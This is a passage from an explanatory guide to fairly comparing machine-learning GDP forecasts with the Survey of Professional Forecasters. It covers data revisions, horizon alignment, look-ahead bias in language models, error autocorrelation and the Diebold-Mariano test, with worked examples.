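| Second estimate, 4.3 | 1.8 | −0.7 | Model |

Any forecast between 4.3 and 6.1 percent would be less accurate than the survey when judged against the first estimate, but more accurate when judged against the second, four weeks later. Revisions can also lower the estimate, as when BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) cut estimated growth for that quarter from 1.4 percent to 0.7.

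Over many quarters some of this cancels, but not all of it. Stark scored the survey's current-quarter forecasts for 1985–2007 against several versions of GDP:

| Outcome used | Survey's RMSE, current quarter |
|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 |

The RMSE rises by a third even though the forecasts are identical in every row, so two papers that report RMSEs of 1.4 and 1.9 for the survey may be consistent with each other.

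The survey's lead over the autoregressions also depended on the outcome. It was nearly 20 percent on first releases and considerably smaller on later figures. Stark concludes that the forecasters are better at predicting the early releases than the later ones. That may be so, since professionals study how BEA puts its first estimate together. But the lead would shrink even if they had no such knack. Suppose the survey's RMSE is 1.40 on first releases and a model's is 1.75, a lead of 20 percent. If later revisions are unpredictable, they add the same amount to both mean squared errors. Raising the survey's RMSE to 1.87 takes an addition of 1.54:

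survey: √(1.40² + 1.54) = 1.87

model: √(1.75² + 1.54) = 2.15

The lead falls to 13 percent although neither forecaster has become better or worse. Unpredictable revisions push every ratio toward 1.

So scoring against today's GDP data tends to narrow the gap between the model and the survey, which favors whichever is behind. It helps a model more if the researcher also trained it on today's data, because then only the model could learn the patterns in the revised series. Stark found that revisions seldom changed which side was ahead when he compared the survey with simple benchmarks. That finding is less reassuring for comparisons with machine-learning models, where the gap is often a few percent.

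There is no agreed choice of which GDP release to score forecasts against. Garciga and Knotek use the third release, which comes out about two months after the first and rests on fuller source data. The first release is closest to what everyone was watching at the time, while a much later figure is presumably closest to what the economy did. It seems sensible to choose one release before looking at the results, score both the model and the survey against it, and report results for a second as a check. The Philadelphia Fed supplies five versions of the outcome with its error statistics, so the check takes little extra work.

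Changes in what the survey asked about complicate longer comparisons. Until the end of 1991, panelists forecast gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents and their property produce anywhere in the world, while GDP counts production inside the country's borders. From 1992 to 1995 they forecast fixed-weighted GDP, which values every year's output at the prices of one base year. Since 1996 they have forecast chain-weighted GDP, which keeps updating the prices. Fixed weights overstate growth in the years after the base year because output tends to grow fastest for goods whose prices are falling, such as computers.

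A panelist who correctly forecast fixed-weight growth in 1994 will show an error against today's chain-weighted series. A model trained on today's series won't have that error, so scoring both against it favors the model. Stark scored each forecast against the measure panelists were forecasting at the time, and Garciga and Knotek also switched from fixed-weight to chain-weighted GDP in 1996.

### Lining up the quarters

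In the survey's data files, each row is one survey and the columns run forward in time. Alphacast's *Quarterly Professional Forecasters Expectations Survey*, a copy of the data on a commercial site, describes the columns for real GDP. RGDP1 is the published figure for the previous quarter, RGDP2 is the forecast for the current quarter, and RGDP3 to RGDP6 are the forecasts for the next four. Subtracting two from the number in a column's name gives the number of quarters ahead of the survey quarter, so RGDP3 is the one-quarter-ahead forecast. Treating RGDP1 as the first forecast would make the panel appear to predict GDP perfectly, because that column contains published data.

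A subtler slip comes from the two ways of counting horizons. Suppose a paper calls a model's forecast "one quarter ahead" because the model uses GDP up to the second quarter of 2026 to forecast the third. The panelists made two forecasts of that third quarter that could pass for its partner:

| Survey round | Last published quarter | Forecast for 2026 Q3 | Error on first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
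| May 2026 | 2026 Q1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| August 2026 | 2026 Q2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The August forecast is the right match. But when horizons are counted from the survey quarter, the May forecast is "one quarter ahead", so a researcher who matches forecasts by that label will pick May. The model then has an extra quarter of GDP data and three more months of all other data. Pairing the August forecast with a model whose data stop in the first quarter makes the opposite error and gives the survey the extra quarter.

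Stark found that the survey's accuracy drops sharply after the current quarter, so misaligning forecasts by one quarter distorts the comparison more at short horizons than at long ones. The safe practice is to ignore the horizon labels and record two dates for every forecast: the quarter it is for and the last quarter of GDP published when it was made.

The survey's main files date each forecast by the survey in which panelists made it, while the Philadelphia Fed's error-statistics files date it by the quarter it is for and number the horizons from one to five. Merging the two by date misaligns all forecasts except those for the current quarter. The Philadelphia Fed also made a one-quarter error in its report on the August 2026 survey, which it had to correct because three tables showed first-quarter figures instead of second-quarter actuals. The error did not affect the panelists' forecasts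 or the data files.

Using levels of GDP instead of growth rates can also distort the comparison. The panelists' forecast levels start from the GDP figure they had. In November 2026 that was the first estimate for the third quarter, and the revision two weeks after their deadline raised the level by about 0.2 percent. Suppose the median level for the fourth quarter implied annualized growth of 2 percent from the figure the panelists saw. Dividing the same level by the revised third-quarter figure would understate their forecast, giving growth of only 1.1 percent. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) shows the same effect in a chart. A December poll of economists expected growth similar to the November panel's, but its path for GDP is higher because it starts from the revised figure. The published growth forecasts, or RGDP2 divided by RGDP1 from the same row, avoid the problem. Levels also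 can't be compared across decades, because the base year changes.

### Year-on-year growth and the ECB survey

Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. It is much easier to forecast than quarterly growth at an annual rate, because most of the data behind it may already be public. In August 2026, BEA had published three of the four quarterly changes that determine year-on-year growth for the third quarter. The survey's eventual miss of 1.8 points at an annual rate comes to about 0.4 points of year-on-year growth. If one side's RMSE is in year-on-year terms and the other's is at annual rates, the first will look about four times as accurate on current-quarter forecasts even if both sides forecast equally well. The survey's calendar-year forecasts are a third target, which compares one year's average GDP with the previous year's.

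Forecasters in the European Central Bank's (ECB) own Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1999, predict year-on-year growth for the euro area directly. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) evaluates the survey's year-on-year GDP forecasts for 2006 to 2016, only 44 quarters.

The ECB survey also defines horizons differently. Besides calendar years, it asks about "rolling" horizons, set one and two years after the latest quarter with published GDP. In January 2016 that quarter was the third of 2015, so the one-year-ahead forecast was for growth between the third quarter of 2015 and the third quarter of 2016, which is only two quarters after the survey quarter. A researcher who matches it with a model's forecast for four quarters after the survey quarter, in early 2017, has the model forecasting half a year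 further ahead than the panel. But GDP for the last quarter of 2015 came out within weeks of the survey, so a model run at the end of March would have data on one of the four quarterly changes, when the panelists had none.

### Models that may have learned the outcome

The precautions so far control the data a researcher gives a model, but not what the model has already learned. They are enough for a random forest, which learns only from the data the researcher trains it on. A large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including years of news stories, official reports and economic histories. If a researcher gives it only data up to August 2008 and asks for growth in the fourth quarter of that year, its answer may still draw on thousands of later descriptions of the crash. Using information that didn't exist at the supposed forecast date is called look-ahead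 bias, and it favors the model over the survey.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could reproduce exact values of economic and financial series from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to ignore anything after a given date didn't prevent this, and neither did hiding names and dates, because the models could often work them out from the context. The paper's main argument is that once a model has been trained on an outcome, an accurate "forecast" of it could come from either skill or recall, and the forecast alone isn't enough to determine which. Even when tests don't catch a model reciting a figure, that figure may still influence its answer.

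*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested models' knowledge of American macroeconomic data and found it precise for some recent statistics but worse for older ones. The models tended to mix first releases with later revisions, a vintage problem that archived data can't fix. They could often give the correct release date for a single series, but across many series a model was likely to treat some figures as available before the government had released them.

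The cleanest remedy is to test a language model only on forecasts dated after its training text ends, but this leaves few forecasts to compare. For a model whose text stops at the end of 2025, the only usable survey rounds with published outcomes so far are those of February, May and August 2026, which give three forecasts of the current quarter. By the time there are twenty, the model will be obsolete, and its successor's training text will cover most of those quarters. The researcher also has to trust the developer's stated cutoff, make sure that no later round of training added newer text, and switch off web search.

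Another remedy is to pretrain on data that contain no history. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, learned from large numbers of artificial tables generated by a program. Those tables didn't include American GDP, so the network can't have memorized it in pretraining, and researchers can test it on old quarters as they would a random forest. This protection is lost if someone later trains the network on real economic series, and it doesn't keep revised figures out of the table that the researcher supplies.

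### A checklist

The model's forecasts and the survey's also need to cover exactly the same quarters. These are the other points to look for in a paper's description of its data.

| A fair match | The usual slip | Side the slip favors |
|---|---|---|
| The model's data end on the survey's deadline | They end with the previous quarter | Survey |
| | They cover the whole current quarter | Model |
| Actual release dates decide which figures the model gets | The usual calendar, even during a shutdown | Model |
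| Vintages from the time of each forecast | Today's revised data, with or without lags | Usually the model |
| One named release as the outcome for both sides | Today's GDP, for a model trained on today's GDP | Usually the model |
| GNP before 1992 and fixed-weight GDP until 1995 | Chain-weighted GDP throughout | Model |
| Same target quarter and same last published quarter | Pairing forecasts by the label "one quarter ahead" | Whichever has the later data |
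| Same growth rate on both sides | Year-on-year growth against annual rates | The side in year-on-year terms |
| Survey growth computed from the level panelists had | Dividing by a revised level | Usually the model |
| Pretraining data that end before the first forecast, or contain no real history | Asking a language model about quarters covered by its training text | Model |

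## Why are forecast errors correlated over time, and why does it matter?

Once the forecasts match, the researcher has two columns of errors with one row per quarter. Forty rows usually amount to fewer than forty separate trials, because a forecaster who was too low last quarter is often too low again this quarter.

Autocorrelation measures this tendency. It is the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by some number of quarters, which economists call the lag. Here are the errors of two forecasters over eight quarters:

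| | Errors | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0 | 0.58 |
| Forecaster B | −2, −1, 1, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0.00 |

These are the same eight numbers in a different order, so both forecasters have an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 1.22. To get the autocorrelation at lag 1, multiply each error by the one before it, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared errors. For A that is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. For B the products cancel. At lag 2, which pairs each error with the one two quarters earlier, A's figure drops to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. (If the errors don't average zero, subtract their average from each one first.)

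### Forecasts that overlap

Even a perfect forecaster has correlated errors at longer horizons. Count the steps from the last published quarter, so that the survey's current-quarter forecast is one step ahead and its next-quarter forecast is two. These are the two-step forecasts from the last three survey rounds:

| Survey round | Last published quarter | Quarter forecast | Quarters whose shocks nobody had seen |
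|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q3 | Q2 and Q3 |
| August 2026 | 2026 Q2 | 2026 Q4 | Q3 and Q4 |
| November 2026 | 2026 Q3 | 2027 Q1 | Q4 and Q1 |

Events in the third quarter affect the errors of both the May and August forecasts. If there is an unexpected boom that quarter, both forecasts will probably be too low. The May and November forecasts share no such quarter.

To see how large the correlation is, suppose growth really does follow the autoregression used earlier, 1.8 plus 0.3 times the previous quarter's growth, plus a shock u that nobody could have predicted. The best two-step forecast then misses the target quarter's own shock and 0.3 of the shock before it:

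May's error = u(Q3) + 0.3 × u(Q2)

August's error = u(Q4) + 0.3 × u(Q3)

If the shocks are independent with variance σ², each error has variance (1 + 0.3²)σ², or 1.09σ². The only shock in both lines is u(Q3), so the covariance is 0.3σ². The correlation is 0.3 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.28. At lag 2, the correlation is zero.

Forecasts made h steps ahead in successive quarters share h − 1 unforeseen shocks, so an ideal forecast's errors can be correlated up to lag h − 1 but no further. The errors of the survey's current-quarter forecast (h = 1) should therefore have no autocorrelation, while those of its longest forecast (h = 5) can have some up to lag 4. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) explains that this is why the original Diebold-Mariano test allows for correlation only up to lag h − 1.

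The overlap matters much more for year-on-year growth. If a forecast covers the four quarters after the last published one, its error contains four quarterly shocks, and the next round's error contains three of the same four. Even if quarterly growth were pure noise around a constant, the errors would have an autocorrelation of 0.75 at lag 1, 0.5 at lag 2 and 0.25 at lag 3. The ECB survey's one-year-ahead forecasts have this structure.

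### News that forecasters use only in part

The other cause is inefficiency. A forecast is efficient if nothing known at the time could have predicted its error. Suppose news arrives that should raise growth forecasts by 2 points for the next year, and the panel closes only half of the remaining gap each quarter. Its forecasts will be 1 point too low, then half a point, then a quarter of a point. The errors share a sign because the panel still hasn't fully adjusted to the same news.

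Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed a test for this in 2015. They regress the forecast error on the latest revision to the forecast for the same period:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + residual

For the third quarter of 2026, the survey's revision between May and August was 0.3 points, and the error on the first estimate was 0.9. If upward revisions are regularly followed by outcomes that are higher still, b is positive and the forecasts underreact to news. If outcomes regularly fall short of the revised forecasts, b is negative and the forecasts overreact. An efficient forecast has a b of zero.

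If each revision covers a fraction G of the distance to the efficient forecast, the remaining distance is (1 − G) ÷ G times the revision, and b equals that ratio. According to *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020), Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of 1.2 for the panel's average inflation forecast, so each revision covered about 45 percent of the distance. Across 13 variables in the survey, b averaged close to 0.7 and was significantly positive for eight.

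Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on 22 series from the survey and Blue Chip, with data up to 2016, then repeated it on individual forecasters. The GDP forecasts cover growth over four quarters, starting from the last published quarter.

| Real GDP growth | b for the average forecast | b for individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.44 (standard error 0.23) | −0.15 (0.09) |
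| Blue Chip | 0.57 (0.33) | 0.11 (0.19) |

The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, while individuals overreacted in 14. Both can happen if the panelists don't all see the same news. Suppose each one sees a signal made up of the true news and private noise of equal variance. A rational panelist would move the forecast by half the signal, because half its variance is noise. Suppose they all move by three quarters instead, an overreaction of 50 percent, which is about what the paper estimates. Each panelist's revisions are then too large, and b for individuals is −0.33. But the private noise cancels in the average, which moves by only three quarters of the true news, so b for the average is +0.33.

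The individual result could also come from mistakes in the recorded forecasts. If a mistake makes a panelist's recorded forecast too high, the revision is also too high and the error too low, which pushes b below zero even without overreaction. The paper checks this by predicting the error for one quarter from the revision for a different quarter, and still finds overreaction.

The average forecast matters more for the comparison with machine learning. A b of 0.44 would mean that the panel revises its GDP forecasts by about 70 percent of what new information warrants, and a model could in principle make the rest of the revision. But the evidence is weaker for GDP than for inflation. The range within two standard errors of 0.44 runs from just below zero to 0.9, so the panel's revisions could be the full amount warranted or little more than half of it.

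### Can anyone exploit the pattern?

If errors persist, the obvious correction is to add part of the last error to the next forecast. Liu and Vasnev tried this in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), using the survey's average forecast for the quarter after the survey quarter. Adding half the previous error cut the RMSE for real GDP by 10 percent over 1969–2025, and by 15 percent with 2020–2022 left out, improvements on the survey that few machine-learning models match.

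However, the previous error wasn't available at the time. In August 2026, this correction would have added half the error of May's forecast for the third quarter, which nobody could compute until third-quarter GDP came out on 29 October. Liu and Vasnev therefore also tried the latest error that panelists could have known, which is one quarter older. The gain for GDP disappeared, and adding half of the older error raised the RMSE by 10 percent. Using the panel's current-quarter forecast in place of the missing GDP figure didn't improve the GDP forecasts either.

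The autocorrelations can also be calculated from the two results. If errors have an autocorrelation of ρ at the relevant lag, subtracting half of the earlier error multiplies the mean squared error by 1.25 − ρ, so it helps only if ρ is above 0.25. An RMSE ratio of 0.85 implies a ρ of about 0.53 between neighbouring errors, and a ratio of 1.10 implies about 0.04 between errors two quarters apart, which is the pattern expected of a good two-step forecast.

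If the study scored GDP levels, which the survey's GDP columns hold, overlap between forecasts explains nearly all of the ρ of 0.53. That value is too high for overlap alone if the study scored quarterly growth, where the example gave 0.28. The error in a level forecast is the sum of all the shocks since the last published quarter. At a horizon of k quarters after the survey quarter, that sum contains k + 1 shocks, one of which is also in the earlier error used to correct the forecast. If the shocks are of similar size, the correlation is 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is also the best fraction of the earlier error to add to the forecast.

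| Quarters after the survey quarter | Best fraction, from overlap alone | Best fraction found | RMSE ratio, from overlap alone | RMSE ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The match is very close. Panelists already have some figures for the survey quarter, so overlap alone should give slightly less than a half, and they may therefore also leave a little news unused. But most of the 15 percent looks like the benefit of knowing a GDP figure before its release, and a machine-learning model given that figure would have the same advantage.

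Model errors also persist because a model that has learned a wrong relationship applies it every quarter until someone retrains it. Goulet Coulombe retrains only every eight quarters, so the 51 forecasts for 2007–2019 come from seven versions of each model. Retraining every quarter would help less than one might expect, because adding one quarter of data to two hundred barely changes the relationship the model learns.

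### Errors and loss differentials

The Diebold-Mariano test uses the loss differential, which is the survey's loss minus the model's loss in each quarter. The loss is usually the squared forecast error, and a positive differential favors the model. Diebold (2012) stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the test's assumptions concern only this differential. Its mean, variance and correlation at each lag must stay the same over time, even if those of the forecast errors change.

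Correlation in the errors and correlation in the loss differential can occur separately, as these two invented contests show.

| | Eight quarters | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contest 1** | | |
| Survey's errors | 2, 2, 1, 1, −2, −1, −1, −2 | 0.50 |
| Model's errors | 1, 1, 2, 2, −1, −2, −2, −1 | 0.65 |
| Loss differential | 3, 3, −3, −3, 3, −3, −3, 3 | −0.13 |
| **Contest 2** | | |
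| Survey's errors | 2, −2, −2, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −0.05 |
| Model's errors | −1, −1, 1, 1, 2, −2, −2, 2 | −0.05 |
| Loss differential | 3, 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | 0.63 |

In the first comparison, the model and the survey are both too low for a year and then too high for a year. These shared errors cancel when we compare the two, so they give little indication of which is better, and the more accurate forecast changes irregularly. Diebold considers such cancellation likely in practice because forecasters draw on much of the same information. In the second comparison, neither set of errors has a pattern in its signs, but the model is more accurate for a whole year and the survey for the whole of the next. A model that does well in calm years and badly in turbulent ones would produce a similar pattern.

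Researchers can't judge how strongly the loss differential is correlated over time just by checking whether the forecast errors look random. Overlapping forecast horizons can still make it correlated, because each quarter's losses depend on some of the same shocks as the previous quarter's.

### What forty quarters are worth

Positive autocorrelation makes an average less reliable. If the loss differential has variance σ² and its quarters are independent, the average over n quarters has a variance of σ² ÷ n. With autocorrelations ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, the variance is approximately:

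variance of the average = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

The 2s are there because squaring a sum counts every pair of quarters twice. Multiplying σ² by the bracket gives the long-run variance, which the Diebold-Mariano test has to estimate.

Suppose the autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag 1 and halves with each further lag, to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These add up to 1, so the bracket is 3 and the variance of the average triples. Forty such quarters therefore have an effective sample size of about 13, meaning they give as much information about the average as 13 independent quarters. For any autocorrelation that starts at ρ and is multiplied by ρ at each further lag, the bracket is (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ).

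| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Variance multiplied by | Effective size of 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 7 |

If forecast errors have an autocorrelation of 0.5, a researcher would need 120 quarters, or thirty years, of forecasts to get as much information as 40 independent quarters provide. Goulet Coulombe warns that the post-pandemic results rest on only 13 to 17 quarters and treats them as suggestive. At the same autocorrelation, 13 quarters would provide about as much information as four independent ones.

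The standard error of the average is the square root of its variance, so here it rises by 73 percent. Suppose the loss differential averages 2 over 40 quarters, with a standard deviation of 5. If the quarters are independent, the average is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call a clear win for the model. Accounting for the autocorrelation reduces this to about 1.5 standard errors, and luck becomes a reasonable explanation.

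### Reading a correlogram

A correlogram is a bar chart of the autocorrelations, with the lag along the bottom. Software usually adds a band at about ±2 ÷ √n, which is ±0.32 for 40 quarters. Even if the series has no autocorrelation, roughly one bar in twenty will fall outside the band, so a single spike at lag 7 is probably due to chance.

In a correlogram of forecast errors, the number of tall bars to expect depends on the forecast horizon. A two-step forecast may have a tall bar at lag 1, but the rest should be close to zero. Bars that shrink slowly over many lags suggest that the forecaster keeps missing the same thing. The loss differential needs its own correlogram because the Diebold-Mariano test is based on the differential. Diebold also recommends plotting the differential itself and checking it for trends and breaks. A lasting change in which forecaster is more accurate, as in the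 second contest above, can look like ordinary autocorrelation in the correlogram.

Forty quarters is a short series for estimating autocorrelation. If the true autocorrelation is 0.3, the estimate will fall inside the band about half the time, even though autocorrelation of that size nearly doubles the variance of the average. Estimates from short series also tend to be too low, by about 0.07 when the true value is 0.5. A single extreme quarter can dominate every bar, so the chart is worth redrawing without 2020.

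## How does the Diebold-Mariano test work?

Diebold opens with two forecasts of US inflation, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one inferred from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose the survey's mean squared error over some period is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92, which makes the survey's RMSE about 3 percent lower. Even if both were equally accurate in the long run, their mean squared errors over a particular run of quarters would almost never match exactly, so the survey's lower error could be due to luck rather than better forecasting.

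The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test measures how likely chance alone is to produce a gap in accuracy as large as the one observed between two forecasts. Diebold and Roberto Mariano wrote the paper in the summer of 1991, and *Econometrica* rejected it after a long delay. Diebold recalls a quarter-page report whose writer was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published the paper in 1995, and by 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations.

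### From errors to one number

The researcher starts by choosing a loss, which measures how bad a forecast error is. Squared error and absolute error are the usual choices, but Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, allow many others, including losses that treat forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low. For example, a finance ministry that overspends when growth disappoints might weight errors from high forecasts twice as heavily.

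The loss differential in quarter t, dₜ, is the survey's loss minus the model's. Its average over all n quarters, d̄, is the survey's average loss minus the model's. In Diebold's example, which compares the survey with the bond market instead of a model, d̄ is 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12.

To judge whether −0.12 is a lot, the researcher needs to know how much such an average varies by chance. This takes the autocovariances of the differential, which measure how far quarters j apart move together:

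γⱼ = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄)

At j = 0 this is the ordinary variance, and dividing γⱼ by γ₀ gives the autocorrelation at lag j. For h-step forecasts, the original test adds up the autocovariances as far as lag h − 1:

long-run variance = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

The last step divides the average by its standard error:

DM = d̄ ÷ √(long-run variance ÷ n)

The hypothesis under test, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is that the two forecasters have the same expected loss:

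H₀: E(dₜ) = 0

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes and not only those that occurred. If the null hypothesis is true and there are many quarters, the DM statistic follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only 5 percent of that distribution lies outside the critical values of ±1.96. A statistic beyond them would be unlikely if the forecasters were equally accurate, so researchers reject the null hypothesis "at the 5 percent level". Many papers instead report a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value below 0.05 is equivalent to a rejection at the 5 percent level.

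### What the test assumes

Diebold's single assumption is that the loss differential's mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time. The variance must also be finite and greater than zero. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, add that the autocovariances must shrink toward zero reasonably quickly as the lag grows. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, found a case where the variance is zero. Two of the autoregressions that the Philadelphia Fed publishes as benchmarks give identical forecasts at the shortest horizon, so every loss differential between them is zero and the DM statistic is zero divided by zero.

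Forecast errors can be biased, skewed or correlated over time, and the survey's errors can be correlated with the model's. A standard comparison of two independent samples would therefore be unreliable. The DM test avoids this problem by using a single series of differences in loss between the two forecasts.

The assumption doesn't restrict how the forecasts are made, so the test can be applied to a survey. Nobody could write down the model behind the panel's median, but the researcher needs only the forecast errors. The same is true of forecasts taken from bond prices, prediction markets or a consultancy's secret model. Machine-learning forecasts are more complicated, because training and selecting a model on past data adds estimation error.

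Diebold concedes that no economic series satisfies the assumption exactly, but defends it as a useful approximation. One of his arguments is that instability, like shared forecast errors, may cancel in the differential. But instability cancels only if it adds the same amount to both losses. Suppose the survey's RMSE is 1 and the model's is 1.2, and both double when the economy becomes twice as volatile. The expected differential under squared error goes from 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 to 4 − 5.76 = −1.76, although relative accuracy hasn't changed.

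Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, showed that the test rejects too rarely when the mean loss differential changes over time. The long-run variance uses each quarter's distance from the overall average, so a slow movement in the true mean enters the calculation as persistent noise and inflates the standard error. This also makes real differences in accuracy harder to detect. In one of their simulations, the expected differential moved smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5 over 75 quarters, around independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two forecasters were equally accurate on average, so a 5 percent test should have rejected in 5 percent of the simulations, but it rejected in only 0.2 percent. Measuring each quarter's distance from a local average instead, as they propose, raised the rejection rate to 4.7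 percent.

### Forty quarters from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has 40 quarters of two-step forecasts from a model and from the survey, and measures loss by squared error. The loss differential averages 0.72 in the model's favor. It has a variance of 4 and a first autocovariance of 1.2, which is an autocorrelation of 0.3.

A researcher who forgets about the autocorrelation divides by the ordinary standard error:

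0.72 ÷ √(4 ÷ 40) = 0.72 ÷ 0.316 = 2.28

That is beyond 1.96, so the model appears to have won. But two-step forecasts overlap, so the long-run variance should include the first autocovariance, which makes it 4 + 2 × 1.2 = 6.4:

0.72 ÷ √(6.4 ÷ 40) = 0.72 ÷ 0.400 = 1.80

This no longer reaches 1.96. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two further adjustments for short samples, and they have become standard. Deviations from a sample's own average are on the whole smaller than deviations from the true mean, so the estimated long-run variance tends to be too low. The correction multiplies the DM statistic by:

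√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ n) ÷ n]

With n = 40 and h = 2, this is √(37.05 ÷ 40), or 0.962, and the statistic falls to 1.73. The other adjustment uses Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. Its fatter tails allow for uncertainty in the estimated variance. For 40 quarters, the 5 percent critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.02.

| Calculation | Standard error | Statistic | 5 percent critical value | Equal accuracy rejected? |
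|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring autocorrelation | 0.316 | 2.28 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Including the first autocovariance | 0.400 | 1.80 | 1.96 | No |
| With the 1997 correction | 0.416 | 1.73 | 2.02 | No |

Every row uses the same forecasts and outcomes. Nearly all of the change between rows comes from one autocovariance. The 1997 correction adds little at this horizon but matters more at longer ones. For 40 quarters, its multiplier is 0.887 at five steps ahead, the survey's longest horizon, and 0.987 at one step ahead, where the corrected test is the ordinary t-test of an average.

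Persistence in the loss differences shrinks the statistic toward zero, whichever forecast is more accurate. Goulet Coulombe points out that two models can reduce the average loss by the same amount and still get different DM statistics, because one model's gains are steadier or come less in streaks.

### How many autocovariances, and at what weight?

The long-run variance is the only difficult part of the calculation, because researchers have to make choices such as how many lags to include. Stopping at lag h − 1 is right for ideal forecasts, but inefficient use of news can create correlation at longer lags. Harvey and colleagues noted in 2017 that alternating spells of calm and turbulence can do the same. In both cases, more lags are needed.

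Small autocorrelations also add up. Diebold and Lopez warn that the correction can be substantial even if the differential is only weakly correlated over time. If the differential for five-step forecasts has an autocorrelation of just 0.1 at each of the four lags, its long-run variance is 80 percent higher than its ordinary variance, which is enough to reduce a statistic of 2.28 to 1.70. On a correlogram for 40 quarters, all four bars would sit well inside the band, so most people would miss the correlation.

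A further complication is that the plain sum of autocovariances can come out negative when the estimates are noisy, and a negative variance has no square root. Many researchers therefore use Bartlett weights, which rule this out by counting distant lags for less. If m is the longest lag in the sum, lag j gets a weight of 1 − j ÷ (m + 1). With m = 1, the first autocovariance in the worked case counts for half:

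4 + 2 × ½ × 1.2 = 5.2

The statistic before the 1997 correction is then 2.00, which is above the normal critical value of 1.96 but below the t critical value of 2.02. A paper that reports only "DM test, 5 percent level" doesn't give enough detail to reproduce a result this close. For short samples, Coroneo and Iacone recommend other critical values that depend on how the researcher estimated the long-run variance.

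### The test as a regression

The whole procedure fits into one line of regression software:

dₜ = μ + uₜ

This is a regression of the loss differential on only a constant. The least-squares estimate of μ is the average loss differential, d̄, and u is what remains in each quarter. The default standard error in most software assumes that quarters are independent, so the researcher instead uses a heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) standard error, which allows for changing variance and for correlation over time. Dividing d̄ by its HAC standard error gives the DM statistic.

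The regression form makes the test easy to extend. Diebold suggests adding a variable for the business cycle, to find out whether the advantage depends on the state of the economy:

dₜ = a + b × Rₜ + uₜ

Here R is 1 in a recession quarter and 0 otherwise, so the average differential is a in normal times and a + b in recessions. Suppose four of the 40 quarters in the worked case fell in a recession. The differential averaged −3.6 in those four and 1.2 in the other 36, which gives the overall average of 0.72. The regression gives a = 1.2 and b = −4.8. The model was more accurate in normal times, but the survey was much more accurate in the recession. If b is several standard errors from zero, the overall average of 0.72 does not describe the difference in accuracy in either normal times or recessions.

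Actual survey forecasts show something similar. Demetrescu and colleagues compared the survey with autoregressions and no-change forecasts for GDP, inflation, unemployment and housing starts, using data up to February 2026. The survey's advantage came mainly from recessions, which are typically short, and the simple methods did about as well in quieter times. DM tests mostly found no significant difference. Tests designed to detect short episodes of superior accuracy found many more significant differences.

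No single quarter, not even the spring of 2020, can produce a significant result by itself. Suppose two forecasters tie in 39 quarters and one is far more accurate in the fortieth. A larger margin in that quarter raises the average loss differential and its standard error in the same proportion, so with one-step forecasts the DM statistic is 1.01 whether the margin is 5 or 5,000.

An advantage that comes and goes with recessions doesn't necessarily violate the test's assumption. Diebold notes that the assumption may still hold if the switches follow a stable pattern, so that the chance of being in either state stays the same. But forty quarters may contain only one recession, which is very little evidence about that pattern or about b. The National Bureau of Economic Research also announces the start of a recession months after the fact, so a large b explains past results but can't be used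 to choose between forecasts today. R would have to be something known at the forecast date, such as a recent rise in unemployment, to be useful for that choice.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

The tests so far have been two-sided, so they reject equal accuracy if either forecaster is far enough ahead, with 2.5 percent of the distribution in each tail. A one-sided test rejects it only for a difference in one direction, for example if the model is better, and puts the whole 5 percent in that tail. This lowers the critical value for 40 quarters from 2.02 to 1.68.

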